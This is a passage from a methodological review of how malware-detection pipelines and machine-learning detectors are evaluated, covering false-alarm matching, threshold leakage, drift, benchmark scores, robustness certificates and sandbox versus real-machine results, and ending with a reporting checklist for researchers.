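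In a set of 10,000 files that includes 100 pieces of malware, the stock tree would catch 75 and raise 28 false alarms. SLIFER with the new thresholds would catch 92 and raise 604. It would therefore raise 576 more false alarms to catch 17 more pieces of malware, or about 34 for each extra piece. SLIFER is the better choice only if missing a piece of malware does more damage than 34 false alarms. If malware made up 0.1% of files instead, SLIFER would raise about 340 more false alarms for each extra piece caught.

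Both comparisons are valid. The matched comparison tests whether SLIFER separates malware from harmless programs better than the tree does, and on this evidence it doesn't. The numbers for 10,000 files help a customer choose between two finished products, since the thresholds come with the products. A 6% false-alarm rate would be far too high for most customers, so a comparison at 1% or below would be more useful.

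### Matching a pipeline that contains fixed rules

SLIFER cannot be compared with the tree at a false-alarm rate of 0.28%, because its signatures alone flag 0.89% of the harmless programs. The simplest solution, which Ponte and colleagues used, is to adjust the single model to match the pipeline's rate. This is fair to both detectors as long as somebody would want to use them at that rate.

Signatures on their own have a single operating point, so the other detector has to be adjusted to match their false-alarm rate. On the newer collection, the stock tree doesn't need this adjustment, because it already detects more malware than the signatures (75% against 34%) with a third of the false alarms.

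A pipeline with several thresholds raises a further problem, because many combinations can produce the same total rate. One combination might spend most of the permitted false alarms on MalConv and another might spend them on the tree, with very different detection rates. To give the pipeline its best chance, a researcher can set a limit B and choose the thresholds that

maximise T, with F ≤ B.

Repeating this for several false-alarm limits gives the pipeline its own curve, which readers can compare with a single model's ROC curve at whatever false-alarm rate they care about. Choosing thresholds to maximize F1 doesn't allow this comparison, because those thresholds also fix the false-alarm rate.

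A researcher who wants to compare models rather than whole products should put the same signatures in front of each model, as in filtered training.

Tests that remove a stage from a pipeline should also compare the versions at the same false-alarm rate. With the new thresholds, SLIFER without emulation detects about 89% of the newer collection (calculated from its rates for the seven malware types) at 4.7% false alarms. With emulation, it detects 92% at 6.1%. Nebula seems to add three points of detection, but false alarms also rise by 1.4 points. Lowering MalConv's or the tree's threshold until the shorter pipeline reached 6.1% false alarms might have detected as much malware without emulation. Ponte and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so the value of the dynamic stage at a fixed false-alarm rate remains unknown.

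### Why thresholds need separate data

A threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on one set of files can give a very different rate on another. The default thresholds for MalConv and the tree were both set to give a 1% false-alarm rate on the models' original test sets. On SLIFER's newer collection, the same thresholds gave rates of 4.8% for MalConv and 0.28% for the tree, a seventeenfold difference.

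Nebula and Quo Vadis had an advantage in the stock comparison because Ponte and colleagues set the two detectors' thresholds on the newer collection and then tested them on it. This kept their false-alarm rates there close to 1%, at 0.78% and 0.92%. On the older collection, the same thresholds gave 2.3% and 1.5%.

Choosing a threshold on the test files makes a detector look more reliable than it is, because the threshold fits the quirks of those files. The remedy is to use separate data for training the models, choosing thresholds and running the final test. *MalBERT-Temporal*, which presents a Transformer that reads EMBER-style features, does this. It trains on files from before 2020, calibrates each model on a fixed validation set and tests on files from 2020.

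SLIFER's comparison on the second half of the files is sound in this respect because the thresholds were chosen on the first half. Its detection rate fell from 96.2% on the first half to between 92% and 94% on the second. Chance is an unlikely explanation with more than 11,000 malware samples in each half, even after a search over thousands of combinations. SLIFER also scored 96.1% when the set for choosing thresholds contained 80% of the files, which would be odd if the first half had just been easier. Failed analyses may be counted differently in the two figures, but Ponte and colleagues don't discuss the gap.

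Detectors matched on their overall false-alarm rate may still differ on particular kinds of file. The thresholds for the single models were meant to give a rate of 6.7% across both collections together, but MalConv flagged 2.7% of the harmless programs in one and 5.7% in the other. A customer's software could differ from both collections.

### How many harmless files a test needs

A low false-alarm rate is estimated from only a few flagged files, so the estimate is imprecise. The stock tree flagged about 28 of 10,000 harmless programs. If those programs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would be about 0.19% to 0.40% (calculated here). At a rate of 0.1%, a test with 5,000 harmless programs would produce around five false alarms, and the interval would be 0.03% to 0.23%. Two detectors that both measured 0.1% in such a test could easily have true rates that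 differ by a factor of three or more.

The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of false alarms, not on the number of files. Estimating a rate to within about 20% of its value takes roughly 100 false alarms, which requires 10,000 harmless files at a rate of 1%, 100,000 at 0.1% and a million at 0.01%. SLIFER's newer collection is large enough to estimate a rate of 1% this precisely, but not a rate of 0.1%.

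The threshold is uncertain as well. If it is set on 5,000 harmless files, the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate depends on the five or so files with the highest scores, and a different sample might have given a quite different threshold. A confidence interval for the detection rate ignores this uncertainty if it treats the threshold as fixed. A better method is to resample the data many times, choose the threshold again each time, and record how much the detection rate varies.

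Even that interval will be too narrow if the files resemble one another. The signatures' false alarms included a group of Python installers, and a detector that flags one of them is likely to flag the others. Ten such files provide less information than ten unrelated programs, so a researcher should sample whole groups of related files.

When two detectors run on the same files, it makes sense to compare them on the files where they disagree. The detection rates of SLIFER and the tree differ by three percentage points on about 8,750 malware samples, or roughly 260 files, which is too many to explain by chance in the choice of samples. Most of the doubt about that result comes from the search range and the unequal false-alarm rates.

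Software can account for some of this uncertainty when it picks a threshold. The documentation of MAPIE, a Python library, shows a method for reaching a target precision at a stated level of confidence. The method uses part of the calibration data to choose the order in which to test thresholds, then tests them in that order on the remaining data. For a malware detector, the calibration data would need a realistic share of malware, because a precision guaranteed on mostly malicious files would not hold on an ordinary computer.

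### When missing malware is the worst outcome

Some users would accept many false alarms to avoid a single infection. In *An Explainable Hybrid Pipeline for Malware Classification*, Ardito, Loseto and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining static and dynamic features and found that the better one depended on the goal. They used a public data set with both kinds of features for every program, and corrected it to remove leakage of information about the test files into training.

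Their early-fusion model puts all the features into one set of boosted trees. Their late-fusion model uses a random forest for the static features and boosted trees for the dynamic ones, and takes a weighted average of the two outputs. They chose the weights using validation data, not test data. They also calibrated the dynamic model, adjusting its scores to behave like probabilities, which differs from SLIFER's search for thresholds.

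Early fusion had the best overall scores for sorting programs into classes. Late fusion did best at separating malware from harmless programs when the priority was to miss as little malware as possible. It caught 99.98% of the malware, missing one sample, but it also flagged 19.47% of the harmless programs as malware.

These two results differ in task as well as goal. Labeling ransomware as spyware counts as a classification error, but the model has still raised an alarm, and someone who only wants to block malware may not care about the label.

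In a sample of 10,000 files, 1% of them malware, the late-fusion model would catch nearly all 100 malicious files but also flag about 1,930 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twenty would be correct. That might be acceptable in a laboratory that examines every suspicious file anyway, or in a first stage that only selects files for slower analysis, but the model would be unusable in an antivirus product that deletes the files it flags.

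Like a low false-alarm rate, the near-perfect detection rate is uncertain because it rests on very few errors. One miss at 99.98% detection implies about 5,000 malware samples in the test, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%, about five times the measured rate (arithmetic). A high detection rate at 19% false alarms also doesn't prove that late fusion is the better design for cautious users. To show that, a test would have to lower the early-fusion model's threshold until it also gave 19% false alarms, and find that it still missed more malware than late fusion.

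## Testing across data, time, attacks and computing cost

Comparing two detectors at the same false-alarm rate can still be unfair if they were trained on different files. For example, Nebula's training files were collected about four years after those of the tree and MalConv, which gave it an advantage unrelated to emulation when tested on SLIFER's newer collection.

A difference in results can be attributed to the detectors only if the training data, test data, attacks and hardware are the same for all of them. For the attacks, this means altering files separately to evade each detector, with the same effort for each, because a detector that faces only files altered to evade another one has an advantage.

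### Leakage and drift

Leakage means that a model gets information during training that it would not have in use, often about the test files. The simplest case is a file with nearly identical copies in both the training and test sets. Leakage can also happen during data preparation. For example, if a researcher lists every file name that the malware in a collection creates before dividing the collection into training and test files, the list will include names that occur only in the test files. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) counts mistakes about where to divide the data among the most common defects in published detection work.

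Labels can also leak information from after the training date. Three antivirus products might flag a file in March and thirty by December, but a model trained in March could not have used the December label. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to use only labels that existed at their training date. They found such labels for all their sandbox files but for only about 24% of the training programs recorded on customers' computers.

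Drift is the change in malware and harmless software over time. Criminals switch tools and software companies switch compilers, so new programs gradually become less like those a model was trained on. A random split hides this because it puts old and new files in both the training and test sets. *DRMD* (2025), which presents a detector for drifting malware, gives three conditions for a test over time. Every training file must be older than every test file, the malware and harmless files in the test set must come from the same period, and the share of malware must be realistic. Without the second condition, a model could do well on new malware and old harmless programs just by telling new files from old ones.

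A common summary of such a test is the area under time, or AUT. If P₁ to P_N are a detector's scores, such as F1, in N successive periods, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of (P_k + P_{k+1})/2 for k = 1 to N − 1.

This measure is the average height of the line joining the scores for each period, so a period with ten files can count as much as one with ten thousand.

### Thirty detectors trained on the same files

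*EXE-Bench* comes closer to equal conditions than any other comparison described so far. Its developers trained 30 static models on the same 600,000 or so files from EMBER's 2017 edition. One model is the EMBER tree. Five are neural networks that take a file's bytes, including MalConv, and the other 24 are versions of four of those networks with a defence that can certify some of their verdicts. Each model gets four scores between 0 and 1:

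- P, performance at deployment, is F1 on a tenth of the 2017 files, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms where the model allows it.
- T, performance over time, is the average F1 on files dated from January 2019 to April 2022, in ten four-month periods. Periods with more files count for more.
- R, robustness, is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the number of bytes the attack changed, divided by the largest possible area.
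- I, speed, is e^(−t), where t is the average time per file in seconds.

The overall score is their plain average, S = (P + T + R + I)/4.

For the robustness test, the developers altered 5,000 unpacked files from the 2017 test set. One attack overwrote the unused parts of the DOS header, and another inserted up to 4,096 bytes before the first section. The third, GAMMA, added 5 to 50 harmless sections, with no size penalty so that it would add as much as possible. Each attack could make up to 500 queries. For the speed test, they processed 1,000 files of roughly average size on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, because customers' computers often lack a powerful one.

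These are six of the 30 results:

| Model | S | P | T | R | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER tree | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn, a network that takes the first 100 KB | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn with voting over fixed-size chunks | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as a picture | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
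| BBDnn with voting over randomly shortened copies | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

MalConv ties with the tree on files from its own period but does much worse on later files and under attack. A vendor who looked only at P would have no reason to prefer the tree. The developers conclude that features chosen by experts still matter in this field. The tree is also quicker to update. Extracting the features and training the tree took about seven hours, but only four minutes of that was training, and an update requires extracting features only from the new files. MalConv took almost 20 hours to train and has to be retrained from scratch for each update.

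### What the four scores leave open

P probably overestimates performance at deployment. The developers split the 2017 files at random, so the training and test files come from the same months, and some test files may be closely related to training files. A deployed detector receives only files newer than those it was trained on.

The later files also come from a different collection, the public release that supplied SLIFER's newer test set, so the drop from P to T doesn't measure drift alone. Aging alone should have lowered the models' scores from each period to the next, but the scores of the six best models went up and down. The developers attribute this to unreliable dates and to small numbers of files in some periods, though a change of source would also fit.

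The dates come from the files' own headers, which malware developers can falsify, but no better source was available. Only 33% of the files were on VirusTotal, and 45% of those had a first-submission date after the month the collection was made, so that date cannot be when they first appeared. Files with implausible header dates were discarded. The ten periods contain 43,504 files, about a third of the original 125,921.

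Even a correct header date shows only when someone built the program, not when it was in circulation. The files dated 2019 were still around when the collection was made in 2022, so they do not represent what a detector would have received in 2019.

The developers weight each period by its number of files because AUT can give a very small period too much influence. In their example, a detector scores 0 on a period with two files and 0.8 on one with 100, so AUT is 0.40 and the weighted average is 0.78. The objection is fair, but weighting can give a large period too much influence. The first four months of 2022 contain 43% of the dated files (calculated), so that period strongly influences T.

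F1 also makes T hard to interpret. If malware made up 64% of the files, as in SLIFER's newer collection, a program that flagged every file would have an F1 of 0.78, the same as the tree's T. Reporting detection and false-alarm rates for each period would resolve this ambiguity.

The robustness score (R) has a different weakness: it mostly measures resistance to very large additions. GAMMA can add several megabytes, and R gives every byte of change the same width on the curve. If the largest change were 4 MB, all attacks of up to 4 KB would together account for about a thousandth of the area. The emphasis on large additions favours BBDnn, which ignores everything after the first 100 KB, because much of GAMMA's content ends up beyond that point. The developers acknowledge this advantage. An attacker who knew about the limit would put the harmless content near the start of the file.

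They chose unpacked samples because altering packed or obfuscated files could corrupt them. The altered malware is therefore more likely to still work, but the results may not hold for packed malware. The certified models had another advantage, since they were tested only on files prepared against other models. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. Their R is therefore an upper limit on robustness, as in other transfer tests, and most of these models still scored low.

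Finally, the ranking depends on averaging the scores. The last model in the table needs about three seconds per file (calculated from its I) and ranks 22nd, but it would rank 4th without the speed score. The developers defend the average by pointing to moderate agreement among the four rankings, and they provide an online tool that lets readers choose other weights. Recalculating the average without T puts BBDnn ahead of the tree, 0.91 to 0.89, so the tree's first place depends on T, the score based on the least reliable data.

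### Why no pipeline appears in the ranking

The developers left out dynamic models because running programs takes a lot of computing resources, but they say that the four scores would work for any Windows detector. The formulas would still apply, but the speed score (I) would decide most of the result. At SLIFER's measured speeds, an even mix of malware and harmless programs, as in the speed test, would take about 3.3 seconds per file, giving a speed score of 0.04. By simple arithmetic that ignores hardware differences, a pipeline at that speed with perfect scores on everything else would get 0.76 overall and rank fourth. On malware alone, its speed score would be 0.82, so the score also depends on the mix of files, which hardly matters for a single static model.

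Ponte and colleagues note in the OBELISK paper that few studies examine pipelines. For now, EXE-Bench can help a vendor choose a static stage, but it does not show how well that stage would work with the other stages in a pipeline.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Testing a detector against attacks can show only that those attacks failed. A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit from a stated set can change the detector's verdict on a file.

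Voting is one way to obtain such a proof. Suppose a detector cuts setup.exe into 12 chunks, classifies each separately and uses the majority label for the file. It labels ten chunks "malicious" and two "harmless". An attacker who overwrites bytes in up to three chunks can change at most three votes, which leaves at least seven votes against five, so the file is still classified as malicious. Overwriting bytes in four chunks could tie the vote, so the guarantee covers changes to at most three.

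Other designs make many copies of the file, delete or blank out random bytes in each, classify every copy, and take a vote. A small edit survives in too few copies to change the result, but this method takes much more computing. EXE-Bench used 100 copies per file. One method needs about 4,000 to calculate its certificates, which would have taken too much computing, so EXE-Bench ranked these models without measuring how much they certify.

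Certificates of this kind suit small edits, but GAMMA's are large. When harmless content fills most of the chunks, it also gets most of the votes, which probably explains why BBDnn did better without these defences. This result doesn't contradict the proofs, because they don't cover GAMMA's edits.

Gimenez and colleagues therefore set no limit on the size of a change and limit its type instead. Let φ(z) be the features of program z, f the model's score and τ its threshold. The detector is robust if, for every program z and every z′ that the attacker can make from it with the permitted edits,

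f(φ(z)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(z′)) ≥ τ.

A detected program is guaranteed to stay detected after an attacker edits it if two conditions hold. The permitted edits must never lower a feature's value, and the model's score must never fall when a feature's value rises. The edited program then scores at least as high as the original, which was already above the threshold. A model that meets the second condition is called monotonic.

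To meet the first condition, Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They assume an attacker without the malware's source code, who can easily add things but not remove them. They then ran eight attacks on each of 200 malware samples that the detector had flagged, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. In this table, a sample counts as resisted only if all eight attacks failed:

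| Model | Features | Area under the ROC curve | Samples resisted | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75% | No |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% | No |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen | 92.3% | 99% | No |
| Neural network | 40 chosen | 89.9% | 100% | No |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% | Yes |

The proof comes with a large loss of accuracy. An area under the ROC curve of 76.2% is far too low for a useful detector, since random guessing gives 50%. Most of the practical gain came from choosing better features, and the ordinary trees resisted attacks almost as well while keeping much more of their accuracy. A monotonic model did not help with EMBER's features, many of which an attacker can lower.

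The neural network and the monotonic trees both scored 100%, but only the trees are guaranteed to resist the permitted edits. The network resisted every attack in the test, but with only 200 samples, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5% (own calculation). Gimenez and colleagues also tested ERDALT, a network that learns from 1,033 altered samples which combinations of features attackers cannot lower. It had an area of 93% and resisted attacks on 96% of samples, but its proof would hold only if the training examples covered every effect an attacker's edits can have.

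A certificate also covers only the edits on its permitted list. Packing a program doesn't require its source code, yet the packer UPX reduces the import table to the few functions that the unpacking routine needs. This reduction lowers one of the 40 features, so the guarantee cannot cover packing.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) presents a certificate that covers random changes in a file's features up to a limit, which is set separately for each file. To apply it to real attacks, a vendor would also have to know how much a given edit changes those features, and adding one section changes many of them at once.

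A certificate for one stage of a pipeline does not always protect the pipeline's final verdict. If SLIFER's tree had one, malware that the tree flags would stay flagged after any permitted edit, because no later stage can clear it. But the guarantee would not cover the 14 points of detection that the other stages add on the newer collection. It would also fail if an edit made the tree's parser crash, because SLIFER would then skip the tree. In a pipeline that can release files early, such as OBELISK, a certified last stage does not protect against malware that an earlier stage has cleared. A certificate for the whole pipeline would have to cover the parser, the rule for failed analyses and every point at which a file can leave the system.

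### Static and dynamic features on the same programs

*A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations* (Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues, 2025) compares static with dynamic analysis, and feature tables with graphs, using all four combinations on the same 32-bit programs. The static table uses EMBER features, and the static graph records a program's blocks of code and the calls between its functions. The dynamic features come from two-minute runs in the Cuckoo sandbox.

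The main data set has 6,792 malware samples and as many harmless programs, with 30% held back for testing. The test malware is newer than the training malware, but the harmless programs had no reliable dates, so the researchers split those at random. A second test used 804 malware samples gathered in November 2024 and 804 harmless programs from a different source.

| Representation | Malware successfully analysed | Accuracy, main test | Accuracy, new sources | Accuracy after packing |
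|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static table | 100% | 99.7% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Static graph | 91.3% | 98.7% | 76.2% | 52.8% |
| Dynamic table | 83.5% | 99.5% | 70.5% | 92.7% |
| Dynamic graph | 84.3% | 98.9% | 64.5% | 73.2% |

The four models score almost the same on the main test, and all of them score more than 20 points lower on the new sources. Most of this drop comes from missed malware, as even the static table model caught only 54% of the malware there. The second test changes both the period and the source, so it cannot separate the effect of drift from that of differences between collections. The packed test covers only the files that UPX could pack, which were 32% of the malware and 22% of the harmless programs. The static graph model flagged nearly all of these files, including most of the harmless ones.

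Graphs took several times as long to extract as tables. For static features, the median times were 0.22 and 0.03 seconds. The times for dynamic graphs and tables exclude the sandbox run, which adds three to five minutes per program. Bettaieb and colleagues conclude that graphs are often not worth the extra computation.

Their attack test is less informative because it targeted only the EMBER-based model. They used MAB-Malware, an attack that learns which edits work, and it evaded that model 99% of the time but almost never evaded the static graph model. They acknowledge that this leaves the graph model's robustness to attacks aimed at it unknown. An attack on code structure, such as MalGuise, would probably have produced a very different result.

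Retraining on the altered malware made the EMBER-based model almost immune to the attack on test files similar to its training data. But its accuracy on unaltered files from the new sources fell from 76% to 53%, little better than guessing. Testing a defence only against the attack it targets can therefore miss a large drop in ordinary detection.

The most useful result for pipelines, reported in an appendix, is that the static table's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 85.9% when the researchers put files without a usable sandbox run back into the static test. They had removed every file on which any method failed, to give all four models the same programs. This eliminated two malware families of 500 samples each, because none of their samples ran in the sandbox.

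Static analysis might still detect those families if the model were trained on them. Sandbox failures had removed them from the training data too. The dynamic models were still tested only on programs that had run. If about 16.5% of the malware fails to run and the detector labels failed runs harmless, the detection rate of 99.3% in the dynamic table falls to roughly 83% (0.993 × 0.835). Using the same files for every method is usually good practice, but here it hid the largest difference between static and dynamic analysis.

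### Behaviour on real computers

Sandbox tests can also mislead when every program runs. Kaya and colleagues obtained about a million records of what programs did on real customers' computers in 2018, from an antivirus company whose earlier checks had not decided whether the programs were malicious. They tested three types of behavioural model, one of them similar to Nebula. These are the approximate best detection rates at 1% false alarms:

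| Trained on | Tested on | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runs | Sandbox runs | 95% |
| Sandbox runs | Customers' computers | 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | 49% |

Even the low figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kaya and colleagues had too little malware for a separate validation set, so they used the test data to choose the best models. The test included only about 400 malware samples from customers' computers, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

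One cause is that behavioural analysis comes last in the pipeline, after signatures and static models have removed the easy cases, so it receives mostly difficult ones. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox test to contain a similar mix of programs, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. Many studies discard files on which antivirus products disagree, which makes the mix easier. Programs flagged by at least one but fewer than 20 products made up 28% of the customer test set.

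Another cause is that malware often detects a sandbox and stops early. Models then learn that a very short record means malware, which is no longer true on a customer's computer.

SLIFER and OBELISK run programs in an emulator both in training and in use, so the change of environment does not affect them. They still face the harder mix of files, so Nebula's detection rate when tested alone on a whole collection is a poor guide to how well it will do as the last stage.

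### What public data allows

Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024 partly to make tests over time easier. It covers 3.2 million files in six formats, with equal numbers from each of 64 weeks. Each file is dated by its first submission to VirusTotal, a date that a malware developer cannot change by editing a header. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing. Boosted trees detected 94.5% of the malware from the test weeks at a 1% false-positive rate, so a few weeks of drift had little effect on detection.

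Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each week but not between weeks, so a test file can still closely resemble a training file. This resemblance is realistic, because new malware is often a slight variation on old malware, but it makes the test less informative about how well a detector handles malware unlike earlier samples.

The data set includes 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.954 on the test with these files. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.997 to 0.57, but that comparison exaggerates how much harder these files are to detect. Malware made up half of the ordinary test and only about 2% of the harder one (calculated), which lowers precision by itself. The same problem affects the result of 0.90 for 75 new malware families, because malware made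 up under 1% of that test.

Comparing good detectors also takes far fewer files when the test files are hard. *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (2023) argues that these detectors make so few errors on ordinary data that a reliable comparison could need over 30 million files.

None of this is enough to test a pipeline, which needs original files that can run, both malicious and harmless, with reliable dates. Each public source lacks something:

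| Data | What it offers | What a pipeline test would still need |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER2024 | Static features, labels and first-submission dates | The original files |
| SOREL-20M | A very large set with disarmed malware | Malware that can run |
| VirusShare | Over 41 million malware files | Harmless programs |
| Customer records used by Kaya and colleagues | Behaviour on real computers | The original files, of which they found under 10% |

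This is partly because researchers generally cannot legally redistribute commercial software. EMBER2024 comes with code for downloading its files from VirusTotal, but this requires an access key. Downloads can also be incomplete. EXE-Bench recovered nearly all of the labelled malware in the 2017 edition of EMBER but only 87% of the harmless files.

Old files cause a further problem for dynamic analysis. Malware from 2017 may do nothing when run today because its servers are gone. Kaya and colleagues therefore used sandbox reports made within six months of a sample's first appearance. A public data set for pipelines would need similar reports, made while the malware was still active.

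### What a pipeline study should report

Each item in this list would have exposed or prevented a problem in one of the studies above.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The source and period of each data set, and how the researchers dated malware and harmless files | A change of collection can look like drift, as in *EXE-Bench* |
| How they separated training, threshold-setting and test files, and removed near-duplicates | A random split makes performance at deployment look better than it is (*EXE-Bench*) |
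| Detection and false-alarm rates for each period, with the share of malware | A respectable F1 may be no better than flagging every file (*EXE-Bench*) |
| Failed analyses at each stage, by class and malware family | Two whole families vanished from the main test of Bettaieb and colleagues |
| Each stage's results on the files that actually reach it | A rate of 95% fell to about 60% on a more realistic mix (Kaya and colleagues) |
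| Where the programs ran, in training and in testing | A rate of 95% in sandboxes fell to 17% on customers' computers (Kaya and colleagues) |
| Which detector each attack was aimed at, and with how many queries | A model that nobody attacked directly can look robust (Bettaieb and colleagues) |
| Detection at several sizes of change, small ones included | Multi-megabyte additions can dominate the score (*EXE-Bench*) |
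| Ordinary detection on new sources before and after adding a defence | Retraining cut accuracy from 76% to 53% (Bettaieb and colleagues) |
| For a certificate, the permitted edits and the share of the pipeline's detections it covers | A common packer can fall outside the guarantee of Gimenez and colleagues |
| Time per file for malware and harmless programs separately, including sandbox runs | Extraction times of a fraction of a second left out three to five minutes (Bettaieb and colleagues) |
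| Every score separately, before any average | Dropping one score moved a model from 22nd to 4th (*EXE-Bench*) |
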